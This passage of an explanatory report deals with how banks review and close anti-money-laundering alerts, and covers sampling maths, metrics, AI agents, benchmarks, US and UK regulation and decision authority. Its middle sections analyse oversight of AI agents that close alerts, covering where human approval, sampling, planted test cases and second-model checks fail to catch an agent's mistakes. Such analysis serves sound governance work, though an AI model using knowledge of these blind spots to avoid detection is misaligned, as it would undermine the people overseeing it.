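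The answer did not change the law. When FinCEN (2025) announced it, the agency said it wanted banks to stop spending resources on work that gives investigators nothing useful. Suppose the larger example bank, with 20,780 alerts a month, escalates one in ten and closes the other 18,702. If each closure note takes three minutes, analysts spend 935 hours a month writing them, which is the work of about eight people. They could use that time to review another 1,870 alerts.

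Without notes, an auditor who reopens a closed alert can see that the analyst closed it but not why. The auditor has to repeat the review and, if the auditor disagrees with the analyst's decision, cannot tell whether the analyst missed the wire transfers or saw them and found a good explanation. The next analyst to get an alert on the same customer also has to start again.

Recorded reasons also help model developers find mistakes in the decisions a model learns from. In the earlier example, a model trained on analysts' decisions learned to treat invoices as a sign of innocence. If analysts wrote "explained by invoice" in their notes, developers can pull out those closures and have someone check a sample of the invoices, which they may never think to do if the data contain only the word "closed".

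But notes can also pass mistakes from one reviewer to the next. At NatWest, later reviewers read that the relationship manager had no concerns and treated this as a finding. A note that records only a conclusion may be worse than no note, because it gives the next reviewer a reason not to investigate further.

A sensible compromise is to record the explanation accepted, the evidence for it and anything important left unchecked. For a routine alert this might take a minute, which would save about 620 of the 935 hours. The software can automatically log which records the analyst opened. Banks could safely record even less for repeat alerts that have the same well-documented explanation. Dropping the note is riskiest when an analyst closes an alert despite a colleague's doubts, or relies on information from someone who earns money from the customer.

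### Checking closed alerts

In quality assurance, someone re-examines a sample of completed reviews to find wrong decisions. If a share p of closures is wrong, the chance that a random sample of n contains at least one wrong closure is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

If the share of wrong closures, p, is 1%, a random sample of 300 closures has a 95% chance (1 − 0.99³⁰⁰) of including at least one wrong closure. For the same chance at other low error rates, a bank needs a sample of about 3/p closures, which is 600 if p is 0.5%.

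This is the chance that the sample contains a wrong closure, which the checker must still recognise. If checkers spot half of the mistakes in front of them, the chance of finding at least one in a sample of 300 falls to 78%. At NatWest, three of the Fowler Oldfield cases went through quality assurance before the police contacted the bank, and the checkers seem to have spotted no wrong closures. In one case, the analyst had written the company's turnover as £51,000 instead of £51 million. The checker had the figure corrected but left the decision alone. The bank's nominated officer, who was responsible for reports to the authorities, later judged the checks "not fit for purpose" because the checkers were not experts and did not assess whether decisions were right.

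A 1% error rate among closed alerts can also mean that a bank is missing a large share of its true alerts. The larger example bank has 800 true alerts a month. If its analysts wrongly close 200 of them, they miss a quarter, but the error rate among the bank's 18,702 closures is only 1.07%.

Of the common methods, only random sampling gives a fair estimate of the error rate across all closures, but the estimate is rough. If checkers find three mistakes in 300 closures, the true rate could plausibly be from 0.2% to 2.9%. To reliably detect a rise from 25% to 35% in the share of true alerts that analysts miss, the bank would need to re-examine about 11,000 closures from before the change and as many from after it. At half an hour per closure, each sample would take 46 analysts one month.

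Risk-based sampling finds more mistakes for the same effort by concentrating on closures that are more likely to be wrong, such as those with high scores, those that rest on one person's word or those on customers with several earlier closures. Suppose the bank samples only from the 5,595 alerts that would also have passed its stricter threshold, and that analysts escalated a fifth of these and wrongly closed a quarter of the true alerts among them. A sample of 300 closures would then contain about ten mistakes instead of three. The bank learns nothing this way about the closures it considers safe, so it still needs a smaller random sample. A rule that sent every customer's third closure within six months to a senior checker would have picked out Fowler Oldfield in July 2014. NatWest introduced a similar escalation after the case.

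Planted test cases, as in the workload test described earlier, measure misses directly. About 330 cases before and 330 after would be enough to detect the same rise. They take a lot of work to build, because a convincing case needs a customer file and months of plausible transactions. Analysts may also learn to recognise them, and someone has to withdraw each escalated test case before the bank reports it to the authorities. The cases can cover only the kinds of laundering the bank already knows about.

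In a blind second review, another analyst works on the same alert without seeing the first decision or note. This keeps reviewers from inheriting their colleagues' conclusions, as happened at NatWest. Leitão and colleagues point out that if every member of a team reviews every case, the team's capacity is divided by the number of members. A bank could perhaps review 2% of closures this way, about 374 a month, which would take 187 hours. When the two analysts disagree, a third should decide, so that one person cannot overrule the other's suspicion. But if neither of the first two can see the customer's file, they may agree and both be wrong.

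A bank with a small budget should probably begin with risk-based checks and a small random sample, then add planted cases once it has people who can build them well. It needs to weigh this spending differently when software closes the alerts, because one flaw can affect thousands of closures in the same way.

### Measures that mislead

The number of alerts closed per hour is easy to count and useful for planning staff numbers. If managers also use it to rank analysts, they reward hasty reviews over careful ones. The analyst who closed the café alert in four minutes could close 15 an hour, while the careful one would finish two or three. At Borehamwood, staff told managers in 2014 that trying to meet their targets was causing quality problems.

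The share of alerts closed on time has the same weakness. The share of correct decisions does too, because an analyst who closed all 20,780 alerts unread would be right 96% of the time.

The percentage of closures that a checker "passes" measures agreement with the first reviewer, not accuracy, though banks often present a high percentage as a sign of quality. A checker who reads the first reviewer's note before deciding is likely to see the case the same way, and even reviewers who judge a case independently can agree and be wrong. In the experiment by Jesus and colleagues, the analysts agreed with each other most often when they saw explanations generated by LIME, on 85% of a very small shared set of purchases, but they were less accurate with those explanations than with the data alone.

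The 2017 review at NatWest, though lenient, recommended that the managers responsible for investigations see figures beyond volume and productivity, including how often the same customer had been flagged and how the flags were spread across relationship managers. By the end of April 2015, these figures would have shown one gold dealer with ten closed flags and a single relationship manager vouching for it.

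## Letting AI close alerts

Most of the 25 minutes in the careful café review went on opening and comparing records. An AI agent can do this much faster, and for all 20,780 alerts that the larger example bank gets each month. The bank must then choose which decisions the agent may make alone.

### Three ways to divide the work

The most cautious arrangement is "draft and approve", in which the agent gathers evidence and proposes a decision, but an analyst decides every alert. Bretton AI, which sells agents to banks, offers something similar. Its *AI agents for financial crime compliance* describes agents that investigate alerts, collect evidence from several systems and draft a full report for review.

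Under "close and sample", the agent closes alerts from a group that the bank has classed as low-risk in advance. Analysts decide the rest and re-examine a sample of the alerts the agent closed.

Under "exceptions only", the agent decides every alert, investigates those it escalates and drafts the reports. People see only cases that meet preset conditions, such as a very large sum or low agent confidence.

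Suppose the agent escalates 90% of true alerts and closes 85% of false ones, and the low-risk group is the 15,185 alerts that would not pass the stricter threshold:

| | Draft and approve | Close and sample | Exceptions only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alerts people decide each month | 20,780 | 8,023 | 3,717 at most |
| Alerts the agent closes alone | 0 | 12,757 | 17,063 |
| True alerts among those closures | 0 | 20 | 80 |

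Both accuracy rates are invented. The agent would probably be less than 90% accurate in the low-risk group, where the launderers look most like ordinary customers.

Draft and approve saves more time the more analysts rely on the draft. If they spend ten minutes on each alert instead of 30, the bank needs 29 analysts instead of 87. If they spend two minutes, it needs six, but two minutes is barely enough to read a draft, let alone compare it with the records. Under close and sample, the bank needs about 34 analysts at the full 30 minutes per alert, plus a few people to check the sample.

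Handing the whole first level to the agent saves less than one might expect. If its 3,717 escalations go straight to second-level review at four hours each, the bank needs 124 investigators, up from 70 when analysts escalated one alert in ten. The bank would need 87 fewer analysts but 54 more investigators, so managers who want a larger saving will be tempted to let the agent do the investigations too.

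The bank could instead have analysts review the agent's escalations before they reach an investigator. But adding an agent can still increase the total number of launderers missed, even if it misses fewer than the analysts do. If analysts wrongly close a quarter of the true alerts they see, they miss 200 of 800 when they work alone. If the agent first closes 80 of the 800, the analysts receive the other 720 and close 180, for a total of 260 missed. The total falls below 200 only if the analysts now miss fewer than one in six of the true alerts they receive.

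They may well do so, because one alert in five in their new queue is true, compared with one in 26 before, so they have less reason to demand overwhelming evidence. If a miss is treated as ten times as bad as a needless escalation, the bell-curve model used earlier predicts that they would miss about 8% of true alerts, down from 29%. That estimate is optimistic because it assumes that analysts can still tell true alerts from false ones as well as before, even though the agent has already removed the easiest false ones.

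Banks seldom say publicly which arrangement they use. In *AI-native managed services for AML*, a web page by the vendor Bretton, the president of Coastal Community Bank, a US customer, credits the technology with shorter first-level reviews but does not mention who makes the final decision. Reviews would get shorter under any of the three arrangements, so this does not show which one the bank uses.

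### How well the models do on test cases

The closest test to a bank's first-level review is L1 AML Bench, which Bretton released in December 2026. It tested 14 leading models on 79 alert investigations (Randall, 2026, *Can AI spot AML red flags?*). A model passed a case only if it correctly decided whether to escalate the alert and wrote an accurate record that a bank could defend.

Gemini 4 Argon had the highest pass rate, at 43%, followed by Gemini 4 Carbon (40%), Claude Opus 5.5 (37%), GPT-6 Astra (34%) and GPT-6.1 Sol (33%). With only 79 cases, a model that scored 43% could plausibly score anywhere from about 32% to 54% on a larger set, so a difference of a few points is not a good reason for a bank to choose one of these models over another.

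On average, the models reached the same decision as the human analysts in 65% of attempts. Only 28% of attempts combined a matching decision with an adequate written record. More than half of the matching decisions therefore failed on documentation alone. Randall's conclusion that "at best, AI catches less than half" doesn't follow from a pass rate, because a model can correctly escalate a launderer and still fail because of its write-up.

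A rate of 65% is still low. An agent that was right about 65% of true alerts and 65% of false ones would close 280 of the example bank's 800 true alerts each month and escalate 6,993 false ones. The real split between these two errors could be quite different, because it depends on how many of the 79 cases deserved escalation, which Randall does not report. Eight of the 14 models missed necessary escalations more often than they flagged innocent activity. A bank would have to measure which error is more common in the model it wants to use.

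The models did worst on complicated cases. Their average pass rate fell to 13% when there were ten or more counterparties. The café alert, with one owner and one foreign company, would be among the simpler cases.

For 11 of the 14 models, at least 70% of the wrong decisions were errors of judgement, and the rest were errors in the data. The models often found the warning signs but reached the wrong conclusion. This is mildly encouraging for draft and approve, because a person who read the list of warning signs could reach a different conclusion. If the model had overlooked the wires abroad, its draft would not have alerted the reader to them.

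The benchmark apparently treated the human analysts' decisions as the correct answers, so a model could lose marks for disagreeing with an analyst who was wrong. Every model failed 24 of the 79 cases. Many of those cases were probably difficult, but some may have been marked against a doubtful answer. Bretton also has a commercial interest in the result, because it sells specialised agents and benefits when general-purpose models score poorly. The benchmark scores do not show how Bretton's own product performs.

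The biggest gap is the lack of a published error rate for people on the same task. A 43% pass rate should not be compared with a perfect analyst's, since more than half of the alerts that Coinbase's contractors cleared failed a quality check, although that check used a different standard. Finding out whether an agent is worse than the staff it would replace requires testing both on the same cases, with an answer key from someone else.

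Another, less detailed test supports the same conclusion. In May 2026, the evaluation company Cove Labs tested models from four leading providers on 110 fraud scenarios written by experts. The best models got one in three risk ratings wrong (O'Donoghue, *Best LLMs gets 1 in 3 financial crime risk ratings wrong*). A wrong rating does not always lead to a wrong decision, and newer models have appeared since May. Cove Labs also has a commercial interest, since it sells model evaluations.

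These tests give a bank good reason not to connect a general-purpose model to its alert queue and let it decide which alerts to close. They are weaker evidence about an agent that the bank has adapted to its own records and restricted to one kind of alert.

### What approval adds

Under draft and approve, analysts would catch few of the agent's mistakes, even without the problems of rare targets and automation bias. Many banks will still find it reassuring because a person decides every case. At the example bank, the agent proposes to close 17,063 alerts, of which 80 are true. An analyst approving these closures is looking for one true alert in 213, compared with one in 26 in the original queue, which makes the problems of rare targets and automation bias worse.

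By the formula used earlier, an analyst who thinks a miss is ten times as bad as a needless escalation should overturn a closure only if the evidence of laundering is about 21 times as common in true alerts as in false ones, compared with 2.5 times in the original queue. Under the same bell-curve model, a rested analyst using that threshold, with full access to the records, would approve about 56 of the 80 wrong closures and catch 24. At 30 minutes each, reviewing all 17,063 closures would take over 8,500 hours a month, or more than 350 hours for each additional launderer caught, whereas the original queue took 13 hours for each launderer flagged.

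No bank will pay for that, so the analyst will get the agent's summary and a minute or two to read it. A summary of the café alert could leave out the wires abroad and the unchanged card sales, as the note from the four-minute review did, and the analyst can't question an omission without knowing about it. If the agent leaves the decisive fact out of 60 of the 80 summaries, even an analyst who reads every summary perfectly will find at most 20 of the mistakes.

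One can put this more generally. The share of true alerts that get past both the agent and the reviewer is

P(agent misses) × P(reviewer misses, given that the agent missed).

If the agent misses 10% of the 800 and the reviewer misses a quarter of those, both miss 20, or 2.5% of the total. But a reviewer who relies on the agent's evidence may miss closer to 90% of those, in which case both miss 72. The bank's records would look the same in both cases, with a named person's approval on each closure. NatWest had this problem without any AI, when one investigator after another accepted the relationship manager's account of Fowler Oldfield.

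An independent reviewer therefore needs evidence that has not passed through the agent, which requires direct access to the transactions and the customer's file, and time to read them. As with a model's score, it may also help to see the agent's conclusion last, especially since the models in L1 AML Bench often found the warning signs but misjudged them.

The agent also should not choose which of its own closures people check. A low confidence score is a sensible reason to send a case to a person, but if it is the only reason, nobody will see the mistakes the agent makes with high confidence. Missing such mistakes is the main weakness of reviewing only exceptions, because the bank can write conditions only for the kinds of failure it has thought of, such as missing data or conflicting records.

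Karataev (2026), in *Adding AI to money-laundering compliance introduces new risks*, argues that success in compliance now depends less on getting information faster than on recognising when not to trust machine-generated information. It is hard to tell from a click on "approve" whether a reviewer has that skill. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* (2026) recommends that rules on human oversight require "a demonstrated ability to override the system", not just the presence of a reviewer.

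A bank can test how well its analysts catch wrong closures by mixing some that it knows to be wrong into the ones they review. If the analysts overturn 10 of 100 such closures, they probably catch about eight of the 80 real mistakes each month. The bank can then decide whether that is worth their time.

### Sampling, planted cases and a second model

Once the agent closes alerts by itself, the bank has to check closures afterwards instead of approving them first. Random sampling is much less useful for checking the agent's closures than it was for human ones, because the agent's mistakes are rarer. A random sample of 300 from the agent's 17,063 closures has a 24% chance of missing all 80 true alerts that it closed by mistake. A 95% chance of catching at least one requires a sample of about 640 closures, or about 1,280 if the checkers recognise only half of the mistakes they see.

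Even when the sample contains a mistake, the bank can tell little about how many there are in total. One wrong closure in a sample of 300 is consistent with an agent that wrongly closes one or two true alerts a month and with one that wrongly closes more than 300.

Planted cases work better for testing an agent than for testing people, because a bank can run a copy of the agent on them overnight instead of hiding them in the live queue and withdrawing the escalations afterwards. With 330 true cases, a measured recall of 90% would be accurate to within about three percentage points. The cases should be private, because a language model might recognise a famous case such as Fowler Oldfield from its training data instead of investigating it.

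The bank needs to repeat the test whenever the agent changes, including when a supplier replaces the underlying model. An analyst with a bad habit affects perhaps 200 alerts a month, but an agent that treats a previously closed alert as proof of innocence will do so for every customer who has one, from the day that version is installed.

But the bank can correct such a flaw far more easily than it could retrain 87 people. It can fix the instruction and rerun the agent on every alert the agent has closed since the flaw appeared. People would need the 8,500 hours mentioned earlier to recheck one month's closures.

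A second AI system would be cheap enough to check every case the first one handles. Bretton advertises quality control on 100% of cases and says that outsourcing companies sample 5 to 15%. Checking every case avoids the problem of a small sample, but the second system may still make the same mistakes as the first. The results of L1 AML Bench suggest that models share many mistakes. The 14 models tested had an average pass rate of 28%. If they had failed cases independently of each other, the expected number of cases that all 14 failed would be less than one out of 79, but the actual number was 24. Faults in the answer key may account for some of the 24, but a bank should assume that a second model will often miss what the first one missed, especially if both read the same incomplete data.

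People who stop doing first-level reviews will also get worse at judging them, and new investigators will have had less practice. The World Economic Forum compares them to pilots, who must regularly fly without the autopilot. A bank could have analysts review a random 2% of all alerts without the agent. That would be about 416 alerts a month, 16 of them true, and would take 208 hours. The analysts would stay in practice, and the bank could compare their decisions with the agent's on the same alerts.

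On present evidence, close and sample is the easiest of the three arrangements to defend, provided the low-risk group is narrow. Repeat alerts with the same well-documented explanation are a good place to start, because the agent only has to confirm that the explanation still holds. Draft and approve makes sense for the remaining alerts if analysts get enough time to open the records. The exceptions-only arrangement would require much stronger evidence of accuracy than any public test has provided.

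### What supervisors have told banks

In the United States, official guidance gives better coverage to the models that score alerts than to the agents that might close them. On 17 April 2026 the three federal banking agencies replaced their 2011 guidance on model risk management, the work of making sure that a bank's models are sound and properly used. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued its version, *Model Risk Management* (2026), as Bulletin 2026-13. The Federal Reserve's version, SR 26-2, replaced its letter SR 11-7 (DSE-Experts, *SR 26-2 vs SR 11-7*).

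The bulletin also withdrew a 2021 statement on managing models used in anti-money-laundering work. The new guidance defines a model as a complex quantitative method that applies statistical, economic or financial theories to produce quantitative estimates. It excludes deterministic rules, as well as generative and agentic AI, which it describes as "novel and rapidly evolving".

In the café case, the guidance would therefore apply to a statistical score that ranked the alert, but not to the fixed rule that added up the cash deposits and raised the alert, or to an agent that closed it. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets, and supervisors will not criticize a bank for not following it.

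Despite the exclusion, the Bank Secrecy Act still requires a bank that uses an agent to have working controls, independent testing, trained staff and a named person in charge of compliance. FinCEN set out these duties again in its October 2026 order against Bank of America, which covers conduct from 2018 to mid-2025. Law360's *BofA's $1.2B AML Fine Shows Perils Of Tech Overreliance* presents the $1.2 billion settlement as a warning to banks that lack empowered investigators and proper oversight of their monitoring technology. The warning is relevant to agents, but the case is not evidence that an AI agent wrongly closed alerts.

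In April the agencies said they would ask for public comment "in the near future" on banks' use of AI, including agents, but they had apparently not done so by early December 2026. In September, Pape (2026) wrote in *AGs warn Congress that AI threatens the financial system* that the federal agencies had spent the year excluding agentic AI from their guidance, while state attorneys general wanted Congress to move in the opposite direction.

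The OCC has since filled part of the gap. Its *Super Intelligence* (2026), issued on 4 November, announced a framework to help examiners assess how banks use AI, which the agency now calls "super intelligence" after an executive order. The framework covers fraud detection and payments, among other uses, and applies mainly to generative and agentic systems. Its central idea is that controls could become stricter as the consequences of a failure grow, however simple or advanced the technology is. For example, a simple rule-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps with internal drafting (OCC, 2026).

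Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) explains that the framework distinguishes two kinds of human control. With a "human in the loop", a person reviews and approves an output before the bank acts on it. With a "human on the loop", a person actively monitors the system and has the "authority and practical ability to intervene". Draft and approve puts a human in the loop. Close and sample could count as having a human on the loop, but a bank that checks 300 closures a month after the fact would struggle to show that it is actively monitoring the system.

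Banks can choose the level of human involvement based on a decision's possible consequences, how easily it can be reversed and how many such decisions there are. These considerations conflict for alert closures. The high volume and the ability to reopen closed alerts both favour more automation, but a bank can reverse a wrong closure only if someone discovers it, which may take years in money laundering. The framework also suggests monitoring rare events that could cause serious harm, as well as average performance. This matters when 99.5% of an agent's closures are right but the rest include 80 launderers a month.

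The framework sets no enforceable standards, and the OCC phrased most of it as what a bank "may" do, but it is still a useful indication of what examiners will ask. In June, PYMNTS's *Bank Regulators Probe Industry Use of AI* (2026) relayed a Reuters report that regulators had begun to raise AI in routine examinations. The umbrella group for state agencies, which supervise about 79% of US banks, published questions, document requests and risk tiers for examiners in September, according to Pape's *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (2026).

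The Bank of England discussed AI agents with the firms it regulates at roundtables reported in February 2026. The firms said that agentic AI challenged the idea of a human in the loop and that traditional validation of models "wouldn't be sustainable" as agents multiplied. They asked for more emphasis on testing, monitoring and limits based on outcomes. These views came from firms that would save money if regulators agreed, although the title of Shaping Tomorrow's *After Human-in-the-Loop* (2026), which quotes them, presents them as a concession by regulators. According to the same article, IOSCO, the international body of securities regulators, has found its members experimenting with AI that oversees other AI, amid growing concern about who controls such systems.

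The firms' objection to approval is reasonable, because approval adds little when one closure in 213 is wrong. Their alternative suits fraud better than money laundering, because fraud victims report many of an agent's mistakes and teams can therefore judge it by outcomes. A money-laundering team would have to rely on planted cases and unaided reviews to find out what its agent was missing.

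## Who may report, hold a payment or close an account

An analyst or AI agent that closes an alert decides only what happens to that alert. The bank may also have to decide whether to report the customer, release a payment or keep the account open. These decisions need different information, and different people often make them. If one decision automatically determines the others, the bank may close an innocent customer's account because it filed a cautious report, or release criminal money because a fraud analyst found no victim.

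Banks divide this authority in different ways. The table shows a common arrangement, with the limits on overruling that regulators expect.

| Decision | Who usually decides | Who can overrule | What the decision-maker knows | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close an alert | First-level analyst, or an investigator after escalation | A senior reviewer or quality checker, who can reopen it | Transactions, customer file, earlier alerts, often a score | No fixed deadline; a "reasonable period" in the US |
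| File a report | US: AML officer, a delegate or a committee. UK: nominated officer | Nobody in the business line | The investigator's findings and recommendation | US: 30 days after detection, or 60 without a suspect. UK: as soon as practicable |
| Hold or refuse a payment | A rule or model, then a fraud analyst; the AML officer if the customer may be laundering | A fraud manager, or the AML officer | Score, device, payee and the customer's answer, but often not the money-laundering file | Minutes or hours; in the UK, at most four business days for suspected fraud |
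| End the relationship | Senior managers or a committee, with the AML officer and lawyers | More senior management | The whole relationship, including earlier reports and the income it brings | No deadline in the reporting rules |

The fraud analyst has the least time and usually knows the least about the customer. The managers who decide whether to close the account know much more, but they also know how much the customer is worth to the bank, which may influence their decision.

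### The officer who decides on reports

In the United States, the bank has the duty to report. Its board must appoint a BSA officer but remains ultimately responsible for compliance, according to FFIEC's *Assessing the BSA/AML Compliance Program*. Appointing an officer does not satisfy the rules unless the officer also has authority, independence and resources. Examiners look for signs of these, such as whether senior managers consult the officer before launching a product or changing a monitoring system.

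The officer may delegate work to staff, and some banks give the final decision on reports to a committee. FFIEC expects a committee to have a clear way of resolving disagreements. It also says examiners should not criticise a bank that followed a proper process and decided not to file, unless the failure to file is significant or they find evidence of bad faith. An officer who trusts examiners to follow this guidance has less reason to file reports just for protection.

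FinCEN proposed new rules for anti-money-laundering programmes in April 2026. Orrick's *FinCEN Proposes Rule to Modernize AML/CFT Program Requirements* (2026) explains that the officer responsible for a programme would have to be located in the United States, and that FinCEN emphasised that the officer needs enough decision-making power and standing in the organisation. A final rule would take effect 12 months after FinCEN issued it.

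British law places a duty on an individual. Staff send their suspicions to a nominated officer inside the bank, who decides whether to report them to the National Crime Agency (NCA). Under section 331 of the *Proceeds of Crime Act 2002*, the officer commits an offence if all of these conditions hold:

- the officer knows or suspects that someone is laundering money, or has reasonable grounds to;
- the information came from an internal report;
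- the officer knows who the person is or where the money is, or the information may help to find out;
- the officer does not report to the NCA as soon as is practicable.

A nominated officer who fails to report has a defence if they had a reasonable excuse. Otherwise the penalty can be up to five years in prison, according to the Gambling Commission's *Failing to report (nominated officer)*, which advises casinos and bookmakers on the same law.

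The words "reasonable grounds" mean that an officer who honestly saw nothing wrong can still be guilty if the file should have raised suspicion. But this offence covers only information from internal reports. If an analyst wrongly closes the café alert and tells nobody, the officer has not committed the offence, even though the authorities never hear about the café. The personal duty therefore gives the officer a stronger reason to read internal reports carefully than to find out what analysts are closing.

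The nominated officer is often also the bank's money laundering reporting officer, who oversees all of its anti-money-laundering work and needs the regulator's individual approval. Guidance from the Joint Money Laundering Steering Group, an industry body, requires the officer to have access to all relevant information and to be free to deal with the NCA on their own authority about whether a transaction should go ahead (JMLSG, 2026). Senior management must provide enough staff and technology. An officer who delegates oversight keeps ultimate responsibility for it.

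A court trying a nominated officer must consider whether the officer followed relevant Treasury-approved guidance. As of 31 March, the Treasury had not yet approved the January 2026 revision of JMLSG's guidance, according to Ropes & Gray's *Revisions to JMLSG Guidance* (2026).

ICAEW's *The nominated officer*, written for accountants, says the officer should have "sufficient seniority" to enforce their decisions when challenged. A junior employee in the role could face prosecution over a missing report but lack the authority to insist on filing it.

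### Powers to delay a payment

A British bank must normally credit the payee by the end of the business day after it receives the payment order. Since 30 October 2024, it has been able to take longer if it suspects a fraudster has tricked the customer into paying. The Financial Conduct Authority's *Guidance for firms that enables a risk-based approach to payments* (2024) explains the limits on such delays.

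Suppose a British customer orders a payment at noon on a Friday. The bank can hold it until the end of Thursday, the fourth business day after the order, if by the end of Monday it has reasonable grounds to suspect fraud or dishonesty by someone other than the customer. If it finds those grounds only on Tuesday, it can no longer use this power.

The extension is counted in business days. CMS's *Payment Services (Amendment) Regulations 2024 (SI 2024/1013)* describes it as a further 72 hours, which is correct for a payment ordered on a Friday, but a bank can delay one ordered on a Wednesday until the end of the following Tuesday, five days past the normal deadline.

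The power covers only sterling payments within the United Kingdom, and not card payments that the payee initiates. Larger businesses can agree with their bank to opt out of it. "Reasonable grounds" require facts, not just speculation. A bank can take a model's score into account, but an unusual payment is only a reason to ask questions, because many customers make unusual payments for good reasons.

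The bank may use the delay only to contact the customer, the police or other relevant parties, and must release the money as soon as it establishes that it should. It must tell the customer about the delay and the reason by the end of the next business day, which is Monday in the example. The bank must cover any late fee the delay causes on the customer's credit card, but it does not have to compensate the customer for a missed investment. At the end of Thursday the bank must either make the payment or refuse it, and the delay does not give it any new grounds for refusal.

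Four business days is much longer than the 30 or 60 minutes that Brazilian banks get. An analyst can use the time to let a customer who trusts the fraudster talk to someone else, and the Financial Conduct Authority allows the bank to use it to persuade the customer not to pay. Persuasion matters because a customer whose bank simply refuses may make the same payment through another bank.

A different system applies when the bank suspects that the money itself comes from crime. Sending it on could make the bank guilty of money laundering, so the nominated officer can ask the National Crime Agency (NCA) for a "defence against money laundering" (DAML). The request is a suspicious activity report that also describes exactly what the bank wants to do with the money. The NCA's *Understanding DAMLs and DATFs* (2025) sets out the timetable for these requests.

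If the officer sends a request on Monday 2 March, the NCA has seven working days to answer, starting on Tuesday. The bank must not make the payment during this time. If it has heard nothing by the end of Wednesday 11 March, it has its defence. If the NCA refuses on that last day, investigators have 31 calendar days, including the day of refusal, to try to seize or freeze the money. The bank must then wait until the end of 10 April, and a court can extend the wait.

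In a typical scam, the victim's money is legitimate until the fraudster receives it, so the NCA will not consider a defence request from the victim's bank. A bank cannot use the payment-delay rule if it suspects its own customer of the fraud. It therefore has to work out whether the customer is the victim or the suspect before it knows which power it can use.

Requests for a defence made up only about one in 15 reports (57,666 of 866,616), according to the Insolvency Practitioners Association's *UKFIU SARs Annual Report 2024-25 and updated SARs guidance* (2026). A bank can operate an account without a defence if the criminal money involved is less than £3,000, but it must still report its suspicion.

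### Keeping or closing the account after a report

A bank can report a customer for suspected money laundering and go on serving them. One reason to keep the account open is that the suspicion may be wrong. Closing it may also alert a real launderer, and the customer's next bank would start with no history of their behaviour.

FinCEN (2021) and the banking regulators confirmed that US law does not require a bank to end a customer relationship after any number of suspicious activity reports. If federal investigators want an account kept open, the request should be in writing and come from a supervisory agent or a government attorney. Examiners should not criticise the bank solely for agreeing or refusing. A bank that agrees must still monitor the account and file any further reports that are due.

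According to Mondaq's *FinCEN and Banking Regulators Issue New FAQs on Suspicious Activity Reports*, several suspicious activity reports on one customer often created an expectation that the bank would end the relationship. A bank might respond by adopting a rule, such as closing every account after three reports. The rule would be consistent, and relationship managers could not contest it.

However, three reports may contain no more evidence than one. If the café keeps making the same deposits and the bank follows FinCEN's optional 90-day cycle, the bank would close the account under the rule within about nine months, even if nobody had learned anything new since the first report. If the owner has an unusual but lawful reason for the deposits, that reason will probably still apply next quarter, so the later reports would repeat the original mistake.

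A better rule would require a full review of the customer relationship after the third report. The FFIEC recommends that senior management and legal staff review accounts with repeat reports, using criteria the bank has set for closing an account or notifying law enforcement. The reviewers should ask what the bank has learned since the previous report and whether anyone has asked the customer for an explanation.

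In Britain, a bank may also need a defence from the National Crime Agency (NCA) before it returns the balance of an account it is closing, because paying out £3,000 or more that it suspects is criminal could be an offence. AMLP Forum's *UKFIU publishes March 2025 SARs Reporter Booklet showcasing latest ML case studies* summarises a case in which a financial institution wanted to drop a business customer with £10 million in annual transactions. The NCA's reporting unit refused the defence, and investigators then uncovered a larger fraud network.

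A defence is not an instruction to make the payment, a finding that the money is clean or official approval of the customer. The National Crime Agency also rejects requests to "maintain a business relationship", because the bank must decide that itself.

### Disagreements between departments

A relationship manager may know that a client has bought a second shop or is about to sell a building, and so could explain an alert in minutes. But the manager may lose income if the client leaves. The bank should therefore ask for the manager's evidence but not give the manager a vote on whether to file a report.

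In *Who Makes the Final Decision about Filing a SAR?*, written for the American Bankers Association, Callaway, Kruhm and Castaneda (2021) say that the BSA officer decides when a business unit thinks a report is unnecessary because it knows the customer and the officer disagrees. They add that banks have been fined after a business line overruled the officer, but they do not name a case.

Giving someone final authority helps only if disputes reach that person. In the Fowler Oldfield case, investigators accepted the relationship manager's explanations and closed the cases, so he did not have to overrule anyone. A bank could require a third, more senior person to decide whenever a second-level reviewer wants to close an alert that a first-level reviewer found suspicious. At NatWest, that rule would have sent both the May and July 2014 alerts to a third person. It would also produce some needless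 referrals, but only where two reviewers had already disagreed.

Fraud and money-laundering teams can disagree about a payment because they are answering different questions. The fraud analyst checks whether the customer meant to make the payment and releases it if the customer confirms it by telephone. But a launderer would confirm it too, and the money-laundering team may know that the account receives money from strangers and empties within the hour. Releasing the payment as "not fraud" should therefore leave any money-laundering alert open. In Britain, the Financial Conduct Authority treats the test for delaying a payment as separate from the test for filing a report.

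The teams also have conflicting duties towards the customer. A fraud analyst who delays a payment has to explain why, while the money-laundering team must not reveal that it has filed a report. The Financial Conduct Authority tells banks not to notify a customer they suspect of complicity, but a fraud analyst can follow that advice only if the money-laundering team has shared its suspicion. Giving the fraud team access to every report would make leaks more likely. A simple compromise is a note on the customer's file asking staff to call the money-laundering team before contacting the customer, although experienced staff may guess what it means.

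### Analyst, officer or committee

The analyst who investigated the case knows the file best. A senior officer usually reads a summary, which may leave out a telling detail, such as the missing fixed expenses that the Dutch analyst noticed. Passing the case to a senior officer also takes time, and analysts who know that a superior will decide may put less effort into forming a view.

A central officer can treat similar customers alike and is further from the sales staff. FFIEC's *BSA/AML Compliance Program Structures* allows banks to centralise compliance or place compliance staff within business lines. It notes that compliance often works best when compliance staff and business lines have a good working relationship, but warns of conflicts of interest when compliance staff report to business line managers. To reduce these conflicts, a bank can give these staff a separate reporting line to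 central compliance, involve them in decisions on reports and account closures, and set up an objective process for disputes.

No published study appears to have compared the error rates of centralised and delegated decisions. The May and July 2014 alerts at NatWest are a reason not to assume that senior staff make fewer errors.

Alert volume also limits how much one officer can decide. The larger example bank escalates 2,078 alerts a month. If the AML officer spent ten minutes on each recommendation, this would take 346 hours, almost three people's monthly working time. If all five members of a committee spent ten minutes on each, they would need about 1,730 hours, the monthly work of 14 people.

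A committee can make better decisions if its members' mistakes are independent. If three people each judge 80% of cases correctly, the majority is right in

0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 0.896,

or about 90% of cases. But committee members usually read the same summary, so one omission can mislead all three, and the bank has paid for three opinions without getting much more than one.

A large US bank could reasonably let trained investigators decide routine cases and have the AML officer check a sample. The officer should personally decide cases where reviewers disagree, the business line objects or the suspect works for the bank. FFIEC advises banks not to follow their normal notification policy when a report concerns the president or a director, so that person should not take part in the decision either. A British nominated officer has a stronger reason to decide cases personally, because the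 officer can be personally prosecuted.

### A disputed payment of £174,000

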